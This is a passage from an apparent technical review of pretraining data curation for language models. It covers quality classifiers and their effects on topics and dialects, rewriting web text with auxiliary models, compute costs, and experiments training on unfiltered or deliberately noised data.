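where p_HQ(x) is the probability of the document in the good (high-quality) set and p_LQ(x) is its probability in the web collection. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives r/(r + 1), where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. The ranking depends only on this ratio. The next table gives an example, with probabilities in arbitrary units.

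| Document | Probability in the good set | Probability in the web collection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Document A is four times as typical of the good set as B, but A is as typical of the web as it is of the good set, so B scores higher. A cutoff of 0.7 removes A. The filter keeps text that distinguishes the good set from the web, and it can discard much of the text that is most typical of the good set.

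Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, using several good sets and different degrees of strictness. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered data, with enough of it that repetition could not affect the results. Accuracy on the easier part of ARC generally rose as the filter became stricter. When the good set consisted of mathematical pages, accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, probably because the selected data became too specialised.

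The loss on the good set, by contrast, usually fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers, the models trained with the strictest filters predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text, even though they were supposed to imitate it and had become better at the benchmark. Both measures improved together only when the good set was the benchmark itself.

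The researchers traced this to differences within the good set. They ranked the documents in one good set by classifier score and divided them into ten equal groups. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. The top group was also closest to the benchmark questions in embedding space. A classifier thus filters its own good set by giving little weight to documents that look like ordinary web text, which happen to be less useful for the benchmarks.

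Unlike the classifier, importance sampling draws web documents so that the selection has the same make-up as the good set. In the example, it would keep A and B in a ratio of four to one. With OpenOrca as the good set, models trained on the importance-sampled data predicted the good set better than models trained on data chosen by the classifier, but were less accurate on ARC.

The most surprising result is that a model trained on data picked by a classifier did better than one trained on the good set used to train that classifier. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web collection as a new good set, large enough to train on without repetition. It then trained a second classifier on this set and used it to select the top 1% of the collection. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new good set.

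This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the "good set" was itself filtered web text. The experiment shows that a strict second filter can improve on a loose first one, but not that filtered web pages are better than an equally large supply of carefully edited writing, which nobody has available for such a test. However, the drop that *DataComp-LM* reported after adding Wikipedia and books is some evidence that filtered web pages are better.

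### A definition based on learning

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that does not depend on a chosen set of good documents. One dataset is better than another, in their sense, if a model trained on it predicts the other dataset at least as well as a model trained on that other dataset does:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

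A perfect learner could never predict dirty text better after training on clean text than after training on the dirty text itself, because the best way to predict any text is to learn its own frequencies. Real training stops early and finds imperfect solutions, so clean text can be the better training data even for predicting dirty text.

They tested the definition by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of documents. Models trained with fewer shuffled documents usually did better even on datasets that contained more of them. The exception was models trained with no shuffled documents, presumably because they never learned what to expect from scrambled text. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters but became narrower with more training data.

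Training on pages that a quality classifier scored higher did not generally help a model predict lower-scoring pages, although it should have if the score measured freedom from noise. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style and subject, and that a filter's main use is to remove bad text on a large scale. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the score mostly tracks style and subject, much of what the filter removes may be good text that differs only in those respects.

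Researchers can also build a filter by deliberately damaging good data. In 2023 Yang and colleagues corrupted working code, noted where the damaged files fell in an embedding space, and removed real files near them from the training data. The method needs no examples of good code beyond the collection itself. However, it can only find the kinds of damage that someone thought to create, and working code with a hidden flaw would look normal.

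### Subjects, dialects and languages that filters remove

The FineWeb team found that its educational filter increased the share of pages on education, history, culture and politics. The shares of business, finance and law, of film and theatre, and of travel and property all fell. The team also used perplexity to measure how well models trained on each version of the collection predicted various kinds of text.

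| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

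The prompt was meant to steer the grader away from technical papers, but the filter still improved the prediction of research papers more than anything else in this table. It made all tweets harder to predict, so much of the loss applies to short, informal writing in general. Tweets in African American English were affected most, and their perplexity rose from 2.5 to 3.0 times that of the other tweets. A model trained on the filtered data would probably understand users who write in that dialect less well, although *The FineWeb Datasets* did not test this directly.

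Ranking pages within each topic, as Ai2 did for Dolma 3, prevents a filter from removing a whole topic. It does not protect a dialect, because informal pages can rank last in every topic.

Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that quality filtering increased the amount of toxic text that models generated. They tested older filters, and the FineWeb team did not repeat the test for models trained on educational pages. The team's perplexity figures do show that a quality filter is a poor tool for removing hostile writing. On nine collections of posts from misogynist forums, perplexity rose by between 14% and 32% after filtering, about as much as on ordinary Reddit posts. The increases were similar because the filter removed informal writing whether or not it was hostile. Developers who want to exclude particular harmful content use separate classifiers trained for that purpose.

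Developers often lack enough good text to train a quality classifier in languages other than English. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (April 2026), Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether languages can share a classifier. They used an embedding model that covers about 100 languages and trained classifiers on either one language or many. They then filtered web text in French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of each selection.

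| Language | No filter | Classifier for that language | Classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Arabic | – | 37.1% | 37.6% |

A shared classifier did about as well as a separate one, and sometimes better. One trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic reached 41.5% on French. These differences should be treated with caution, because using a different random sample of examples to train the classifier shifted the average by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic. The classifier's set of good examples also included versions of MMLU and another exam that appear among the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from selecting text that resembles the tests.

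Turki and colleagues do not know what the classifier recognises across languages. It may detect clear and informative writing, or the layout of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer data, which looks similar in every language. The second explanation would fit the finding that quality scores largely follow style.

They also tried to make the classifier better at distinguishing informative pages from merely fluent ones. The negative examples are usually a random sample, which contains so much spam and page debris that a classifier can succeed by recognising fluent prose. They replaced this sample with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were mostly fluent but not very informative. This raised the average from 40.9% to 41.7% with the French-only classifier, and the Spanish average from 38.6% to 38.9% with the multilingual classifier.

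The best share of documents to keep depended on the language. For French, keeping 15% instead of 10% raised the average from 40.6% to 42.1%, a larger gain than from any change to the classifier. For Spanish, the same change raised it from 38.6% to 39.0%. For Arabic, which has less web text, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%. But the 10% and 20% selections had to be repeated ten and five times to fill the training run, so the result reflects repetition as well as how strict the filter was. The study did not examine which dialects the filters removed, an obvious question for Arabic, where everyday writing often differs from the formal standard.

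Large developers face the same shortage in English once training runs become long enough. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM discard about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a run of 15 trillion tokens like Llama 3.1's. They combine several classifiers, so that a page scored too low by one can still be kept if another scores it highly, and they rely less on fixed rules. They also use a language model to rephrase text, which adds training data without a new crawl.

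## Rewriting poor text instead of removing it

A filter keeps or drops a whole document, so on a cluttered page it either loses the useful text or keeps the clutter. A developer can instead use an auxiliary model to change the text. Some methods edit the page by deleting lines and correcting strings, and leave the rest unchanged. Others restate it by having a language model read a passage and write a new version. The table shows what each approach would do to an invented gardening page, with slashes between lines.

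| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Home > Garden > Veg / ok so tomatos, dont plant out till nights stay over 10C, mine all died in april lol / and water the LEAVES not the soil thats how they drink!!!!!! / Share this! 14 comments |
| Edited | ok so tomatos, dont plant out till nights stay over 10C, mine all died in april lol / and water the LEAVES not the soil thats how they drink! |
| Restated faithfully | Plant tomatoes outdoors only once nights stay above 10 °C. Water the leaves rather than the soil, because tomato plants drink through their foliage. |
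| Restated with the model's own knowledge | Plant tomatoes outdoors once nights stay above 10 °C, about 60 cm apart. Water the soil rather than the leaves, because wet foliage encourages blight. |

The page's advice about leaves is wrong, since tomato plants take up most of their water through their roots. Editing leaves the error in place, and faithful restatement keeps it while making it sound like a textbook. The last version corrects the error but adds a planting distance that wasn't on the page.

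### Editing with small programs

*Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ProX, a system that treats cleaning as a programming task. A small model first reads each document and outputs a command to keep or drop it. It then reads the remaining documents in chunks and outputs calls to two functions, one that removes a range of lines and one that replaces one string with another. A Python program carries out the calls. For the gardening page, the calls would remove the first and last lines and shorten the row of exclamation marks. A developer can inspect every change, which is harder when a model has rewritten the whole page.

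To train the refining model, the team had Llama 3 write such programs for a sample of documents, then fine-tuned models with 0.3 to 1.7 billion parameters on the results. They tested the system on RedPajama-V2 by training 750-million-parameter models on about 26 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Unrefined | 42.1% |
| Best set of fixed rules | 42.8% |
| ProX, dropping documents only | 43.5% |
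| ProX, dropping documents and editing the rest | 44.6% |

The first step, a filter, accounts for 1.4 of the 2.5 points gained, and editing adds the other 1.1. Together, the two steps kept 23% to 29% of the tokens, depending on the refining model, so most of the cleaning was deletion. In larger tests, the gain was 2.4 points on FineWeb but 0.9 on FineWeb-Edu, where a quality classifier had already removed most of the weak pages.

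Refining the data took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, as much as training the 750-million-parameter model on another 12 billion tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that at that size, the compute saved in training barely made up for the compute spent on refining. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model trained on refined text needed only 58% of the total compute to match the score of one trained on unrefined text. They left the refining model's pretraining out of these totals, on the grounds that a developer could use an existing model. *RefineX* (2025), a later system that also edits text through programs, reports a smaller benefit from ProX on text that FineWeb had already filtered, with scores after 20 billion tokens of 40.7% with ProX and 40.1% without it.

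### Restating whole passages

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*. They prompted the open model Mistral-7B to paraphrase passages from C4 in styles such as Wikipedia prose or questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained a new model on equal amounts of original and paraphrased text so that it would still learn to read typos and messy formatting.

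For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite poor and good documents in different ways. The model restated the lowest-scoring text in Wikipedia style, which shortened it from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. It produced 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion tokens of the best text, in five forms that included summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Model-written text makes up 1.9 trillion of the finished collection's 6.3 trillion tokens.

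Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, gave the rewriter more freedom. Their method, REWIRE, prompts Llama 3.3 70B to identify a page's purpose and then write an improved version, filling any gaps. They rewrote every document in a pool that had passed rule-based filters, used a fastText classifier to keep the best tenth of the rewrites, and added these to the best tenth of the original pages. About 82% of the rewrites they kept came from pages that would otherwise have been discarded.

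| Method | Size of rewriter | Text replaced or added | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 7B | Paraphrases as half the mix | The original text alone | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| Nemotron-CC, poor text | 12B | Restated low-quality documents | The same documents unchanged | 52.5% → 54.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, good text | 12B | Four of eight repetitions | All eight repetitions | 55.8% → 56.7% |
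| REWIRE | 70B | Rewrites as half the mix | Filtered originals alone | 42.0 → 44.5 |

The rows use different tasks and models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, so scores are best compared within each row. The two Nemotron-CC rows allow a rough comparison with filtering. The mix with repeated good documents and fewer poor ones scored 55.8% without any rewriting, while the mix with rewritten poor documents scored 54.0%. Training on fewer poor documents helped the model more than rewriting them, although the mixes differed in several respects.

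### What produces the gain

Rewriting supplies new tokens as well as cleaner ones, so the gain could come from less repetition. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by doubling the pool of original pages. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.5 with twice as much filtered web text, and 44.5 when the second half consisted of rewrites. The number of distinct tokens was the same, so the extra tokens explain at most half a point of the 2.5-point gain. At 3 billion parameters, the advantage over doubled web text was smaller, 37.5 against 36.9, and it depended on reducing the rewrites to 40% of the mix, since an equal mix scored 36.4. Models trained on rewrites alone did worse than models trained on filtered originals.

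In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI (2025) ran more detailed tests. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text, and varied the other half.

| Second half of the training text | Average on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| The first half again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| More good web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| Summaries written by a model | 46.7% |
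| Low-quality web text, restated | 48.6% |
| The good first half, restated | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4% |

Models trained on new web text scored 0.7 points higher than models trained on repeated text, and those trained on rewritten text scored 3.1 to 3.7 points higher. Rewriting poor text made it much more useful, but rewriting good text worked even better, although it added no new source material. This is hard to explain if rewriting helps mainly by removing errors. Models may learn a fact more easily when they see it in several forms, or they may learn more easily from text formatted like the test questions.

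DatologyAI sells data curation, and its main results are less controlled than those in this table. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7%, against 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a web collection with little filtering. But DatologyAI made its rewrites from a filtered part of the DataComp-LM collection, so better source pages contributed to that difference. Its model led one trained on model-written text from Nemotron-CC by 2.6 points.

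The format of the rewritten text strongly affects scores on some benchmarks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer rewrites, it scored 38.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on filtered web text. The average over 22 other tasks barely changed, from 36.2 to 36.3. The rewrites probably improved the model's ability to handle exam questions more than its knowledge of facts.

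Maini and colleagues saw a similar jump on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 34.1% when training on C4 to 44.0% when training on paraphrases alone. They suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased, but their other results suggest that the question-and-answer format caused the gain. In a smaller experiment, training on the same rewriter's Wikipedia-style paraphrases gave 36.3%, while training on its questions and answers gave 43.0%. If Mistral were correcting the facts, both styles should have benefited.

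The best way to test how much the rewriter's knowledge matters is to use a rewriter with no more knowledge than the model being trained. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this with 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They pretrained a rewriter on one pass over that text, trained it to rewrite using 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and used it to rewrite its own pretraining data. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted varied test text better than the best model trained on the originals alone.

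Those examples contained only 7 million tokens, so they could not have carried much outside knowledge. Rewriting therefore helps even when it adds no facts, at least compared with repeating the same text. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% when the compute budget allowed three passes over the originals and 71% when it allowed 24. On question answering, however, repeating the originals was slightly better for budgets of up to six passes.

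### Paying for the rewriter

Most studies give each model the same number of training tokens and leave out the compute spent on rewriting. Roberts and colleagues include it. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens, a share R of rewrites, and a rewriter with Nᵣ parameters, they estimate the total as

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, the rewriter uses 2Nᵣ operations to read each source token and 2Nᵣ to write each new one, assuming the rewrite is as long as the source. Rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute as the trained model grows. The largest model in the study had 22 billion parameters, and its rewriter, SmolLM2, had 1.7 billion. With 32% of the training text rewritten, the second term is less than 2% of the total.

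They fitted a formula for the loss to small training runs and used it to choose the share of rewrites for larger ones. The best share for general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. They then trained four models at the larger budget, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the one with 32% had the lowest loss. The next table gives some of the results in bits per byte (lower is better), which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's predictions.

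| Test text | Originals only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Program code alone accounts for a third of the average gain, and SmolLM2 had trained on far more code than FineWeb-Edu contains. On Wikipedia and C4 the rewrites made almost no difference. Much of the benefit of using a rewriter trained on other data therefore comes from knowledge that the web text lacked. The new model still outperformed its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so the rewriter's ability does not limit the new model's.

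The original text in this comparison came from FineWeb-Edu, which is already filtered, so the result supports adding rewrites to filtered text but does not show that a developer could skip filtering. The gain was smaller on the DataComp-LM collection, which suggests that rewriting helps less when the source text is better.

By the same formula, rewriting REWIRE's 345-billion-token pool with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 10^23 FLOP, while training the 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21. The rewriting therefore used roughly 17 times as much compute as the training run it improved, not counting the text in which the model reasons about each page. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this compute can be spread over many training runs. WRAP also used more compute for rewriting than for training, though the gap was smaller, with about 25,000 GPU-hours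 to write the paraphrases and 6,000 to train one 1.3-billion-parameter model.

*Where Does the Signal Live?* (June 2026) compared training sets for medical encoders (models that represent text rather than generate it), and the strongest set also mixed filtered pages with rephrased ones. Filtering raised the density of medical terms, and rephrasing put each term in more varied contexts. The differences are uncertain because the baseline scores have reported spreads of 5 to 20 points.

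### Choosing a rewriter

A larger rewriter does not reliably produce better training text. In tests by Maini and colleagues, training on paraphrases from models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters gave lower perplexity than training on those from a 13-billion-parameter model. Paraphrases from T5-base, a much weaker model, gave clearly worse results, though still better than C4 alone. *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from rewriters above 3 billion parameters, and a rewriter's quality did not predict the quality of its output. These results make a 70-billion-parameter model like REWIRE's hard to justify for plain paraphrase, although REWIRE's task of improving a page's content may require more knowledge.

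In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly how well models prepare training data. The models turned books and web pages from six domains, including law, medicine and mathematics, into questions and answers. The team then fine-tuned base models on these and Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions. Adding the model-written data often lowered scores compared with Dolly-15k alone. No method was best in every domain, though an agent that followed the team's own formats and checking rules raised one model's finance score by nearly 20 points.

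Liang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether a quality score can predict the value of a dataset before training. Many existing scores worked in one domain but failed in another or rated worse datasets higher. Their own measure, which compares a dataset with a sample from the target domain, had a correlation above 0.70 with the results in mathematics, science and medicine, but no measure was reliable in finance or law. The results show that a developer cannot judge model-written data by its appearance and has to train on a sample of it. The study covered fine-tuning, so it does not show that rewriting harms pretraining.

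### New errors, less variety and more fluent falsehoods

Su and colleagues instructed their rewriter to preserve facts and numbers but did not check whether it did. Rewriting poor documents raised the average score, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. They suspect the rewriter may have introduced misinformation.

Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of pages before and after rewriting. The pages that changed most were often very short or contained unrelated items, such as product listings, and the model generated much of the content in their rewrites itself. Rewriting therefore adds the most invented content when the source page has little usable text. Adding the rewrites improved the trained models' scores on tests of factual accuracy, but an average score is weak evidence that the invented details are right.

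Comparing embeddings is also a weak check on accuracy. Maini and colleagues use high similarity between originals and paraphrases as evidence that the rewriter added no information. But swapping "leaves" and "soil" in the gardening advice would probably change its embedding very little.

A single rewriter's errors may do more damage than the scattered errors they replace. If the rewriter makes the same mistake on every page, it produces the kind of consistent error that Krestnikov's models did not discount.

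Rewriting also makes text more uniform. In samples with the same number of tokens, Nguyen and colleagues found the most distinct word pairs in original web text, fewer in their own rewrites, and the fewest in the narrower kinds of rewriting from Nemotron-CC. When Maini and colleagues trained models only on paraphrases, the models became worse at predicting several kinds of text, probably because the paraphrases lacked the symbols and formatting of real pages. *BeyondWeb* reports that varied rewriting strategies matter more as training runs approach a trillion tokens. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia would also remove their dialect and informal writing, even where it preserves their facts.

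Existing falsehoods are a harder problem, because a rewriter that follows its source closely will restate them. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriter to be faithful to the original page, which should reduce invented claims but does not correct errors already there. A rewriter allowed to use its own knowledge can correct some of these errors, but it also adds claims that nobody can trace to a source. Nemotron-CC's treatment of good documents could also multiply a false claim, since one page can yield five differently worded restatements, most of which deduplication would miss.

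Rewriting also removes the stylistic signs that a model or a later filter could use to tell unreliable sources from reliable ones. In REWIRE, the rank correlation between a page's quality scores before and after rewriting was only 0.18, so a high score for the rewrite is very weak evidence that the original page was good.

An editing program preserves more of these signs, but it would also leave a planted phrase in place unless the refining model happened to flag it as noise. Whichever method developers use, they should check claims and sources before rewriting, while each page still has its original wording and web address.

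## Training on unfiltered web text with more compute

Developers filter and rewrite text on the assumption that poor text makes a model worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this assumption for a future in which developers have more compute than they have text to use it on. Given enough training, large models did better when trained on unfiltered web pages than on any of five filtered versions. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that make better use of growing compute eventually outperform methods built on human judgement.

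As in *Nemotron-CC*, the practical worry is that strict filters leave too little text. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered collection from the DataComp-LM project, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, drawn from a crawl of 240 trillion. That is too few for a model with a trillion parameters by the usual rules for balancing model size and data.

### Five filters on a small sample of the web

Most studies of filters fix the size of the model and the length of training, then ask which dataset gives the best result. Mohri and colleagues instead judged each dataset D by the lowest loss it could give at any cost:

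L*(D) = min ℓ(D, M, N), over all M and N

M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training tokens including repeats, and ℓ is the trained model's loss on separate test text. To approximate the minimum, they trained larger and larger models for longer and longer, until the gains levelled off or they ran out of compute.

Nobody can train for many passes over a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, so the experiments used random samples of it, the smallest with about 670 million tokens. Applying each filter to these samples kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered sets realistic. Many passes over a small sample simulate a future in which compute has grown much faster than the supply of web text.

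| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
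| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these rules and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | Deduplicated RefinedWeb documents with a high quality score | 2.1% | 14 million |

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered sets, and the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on all five filtered sets after enough passes, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. Results on three sets of easy benchmark questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

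The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which was written by a language model. All three are cleaner than the raw crawl, so resemblance to the test text does not explain why the unfiltered sample did better. The English filter removed 72% of the tokens, but much of that text is probably ordinary writing in other languages rather than junk. It may contain names, numbers and program code that help a model predict English.

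The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little for a large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The large batch size may also have put the small filtered sets at a disadvantage. Every training step used 524,288 tokens, so a full pass over the original DCLM-Baseline set took only 27 steps. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches can lower the loss when a model trains repeatedly on the same data. Mohri and colleagues tuned the training length and the weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting by discouraging large parameter values, but they kept the batch size fixed.

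### Why the best threshold depends on compute

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text, but that the gains shrank quickly after that. A strict filter therefore helps most in short training runs. In longer runs, the filtered text runs out, and a developer has to choose between repeating it and adding new text of lower quality.

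Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had already reported that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. Gao suspected that the filter was optimising a stand-in for quality too strongly.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how compute changes the benefit of filtering in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on data from a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A widely used filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted their images. When the models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

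They describe the falling value of repeats with a formula. A model's error after n examples follows

y = a·nᵇ + d

where a, b and d are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b is negative, and a more negative value means that the data reduce the error faster. Each repetition moves the exponent towards zero:

bₖ₊₁ = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen the example, and τ is a half-life. If τ is 4, the exponent at the fifth viewing is half its value at the first. Goyal and colleagues fit these values separately for good and poor data, then use them to predict which mix will work best for a given amount of compute. The fitted numbers do not apply to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another and normally trains for 30 to 40 passes.

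Mohri and colleagues add that a small language model may never benefit from the unfiltered text, however long it trains. This fits a result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), where the advantage of more data grew with model size. The standard formula for predicting loss treats that advantage as the same for every size.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) defend repeating data in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. According to Mohri and colleagues, Fang's group found that repeating well-filtered text could beat a single pass over more loosely filtered text at lower compute budgets, but did not test the very high budgets where the loosely filtered text might do better. Fang and colleagues also suggest repeating individual documents instead of a whole collection. Documents with many copies in the original crawl tended to be better than average, so a developer could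 use the number of copies and a quality score to decide how often each document should appear.

Developers can combine filtered data with the full pool instead of choosing one. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), CLIP models did best on filtered data alone when training was short, but a mix of the two gave the best results overall. Mohri and colleagues did not test such weighted mixes.

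### Adding junk on purpose

To see how much bad text a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. The second was additional web documents with their words shuffled. In the most extreme case, they added eight times the original sample's size in shuffled text, leaving only about a ninth of the total intact.

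Random strings and shuffled documents both harmed the 15-million-parameter model. In larger models, the gap between training with and without random strings narrowed. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled documents than without them, except in the most extreme case, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens.

Shuffled documents can help because they still show which words appear together. A scrambled page about France contains both "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected. But these documents were added to the original sample, and by then the model without them was training on that sample for at least the sixteenth time. The result therefore shows that new scrambled text can help more than another pass over old text, but not that scrambling is harmless when it replaces good text. In the tests by Nait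 Saada and colleagues, where developers had plenty of data, models usually did better with fewer shuffled documents. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that junk did the most damage when the useful facts had appeared only a few times in training.

Random noise can have little effect even on a small model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with random tokens. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. They argue that the model can learn to predict noise without changing its predictions for clean text, because a sequence of random tokens almost never looks like the beginning of real text.

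Ru and colleagues' results give little support to their warning that noise could still harm performance on later tasks. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features and tested them on four tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell only with another type of noise, in which the token IDs clustered around one value. Accuracy was then 69.8%, but the drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

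Noise can be much more harmful when it interrupts good documents. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens between the tokens of clean text, trained each configuration 20 times, and counted the runs that diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply and stayed high. No runs on clean text diverged. At 540 million parameters, no run diverged with 30% noise, but all did with 70%. Noise drawn from only five tokens was more likely to cause divergence than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary.

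Larger models diverged more often, the opposite of what Mohri and colleagues found. The number of layers had the largest effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. The placement of the noise may explain the difference, since Mohri and colleagues put their junk in separate documents. A model can detect a junk document and adjust its predictions, but noise scattered through a good document disrupts the context used to predict the next real word.

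Zhang and colleagues prevented these failures without cleaning the data by using QK-layernorm, which rescales the numbers a model uses to compute attention so that they cannot grow too large. In the 540-million-parameter models, this stopped every divergence. Training on clean data still gave the lowest loss on clean text. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only dense models, where every token uses all the parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, diverged about as often as dense ones.

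### How a larger model could keep junk separate

Mohri and colleagues propose that a large model can process bad text in components that do not interfere with the ones it uses for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They illustrate the idea with a model that is much simpler than a transformer and predicts an output by multiplying its input by a matrix.

The data come from k tasks. Task i occurs with probability pᵢ, and its outputs follow

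Y = uᵢ vᵢᵀ Xᵢ + ξ

where X is the input, the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ define the rule for the task, and ξ is unpredictable noise. Inputs from different tasks are orthogonal, meaning that they lie in separate directions, so it is always possible to tell which task an input belongs to. The model's matrix has rank r, which limits how many independent patterns it can represent. The lowest average squared error it can achieve is

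σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ρ + (average size of ξ²)

The σ values, in descending order, measure how much each of the ρ independent patterns contributes to the outputs. Each value depends on how strong the pattern is and how often it occurs. If r is at least ρ, the model can represent every pattern, and only unavoidable noise remains. If r is smaller, the best model leaves out the patterns with the smallest σ.

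Suppose ordinary prose, junk and chess notation make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the text, and their patterns are equally strong and independent. Their σ² values might then be 5, 4 and 1 in arbitrary units. A rank-2 model learns prose and junk but not chess notation. Either removing the junk or raising the rank to 3 would let the model learn both prose and chess notation.

The proposition fits the experiments, but it assumes that the model can always distinguish good inputs from bad ones. Mohri and colleagues did not check whether their trained models had separate components for junk.

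They did test what happens when a model cannot tell the two apart. Before the first token of a document, the model has no text from which to infer whether the words are shuffled. If two thirds of the training documents are shuffled, it has to prepare for both cases. Say "How" begins 3% of ordinary documents and makes up 0.1% of all words. The best prediction for "How" as the first word is then

(1/3) × 3% + (2/3) × 0.1% = 1.07%

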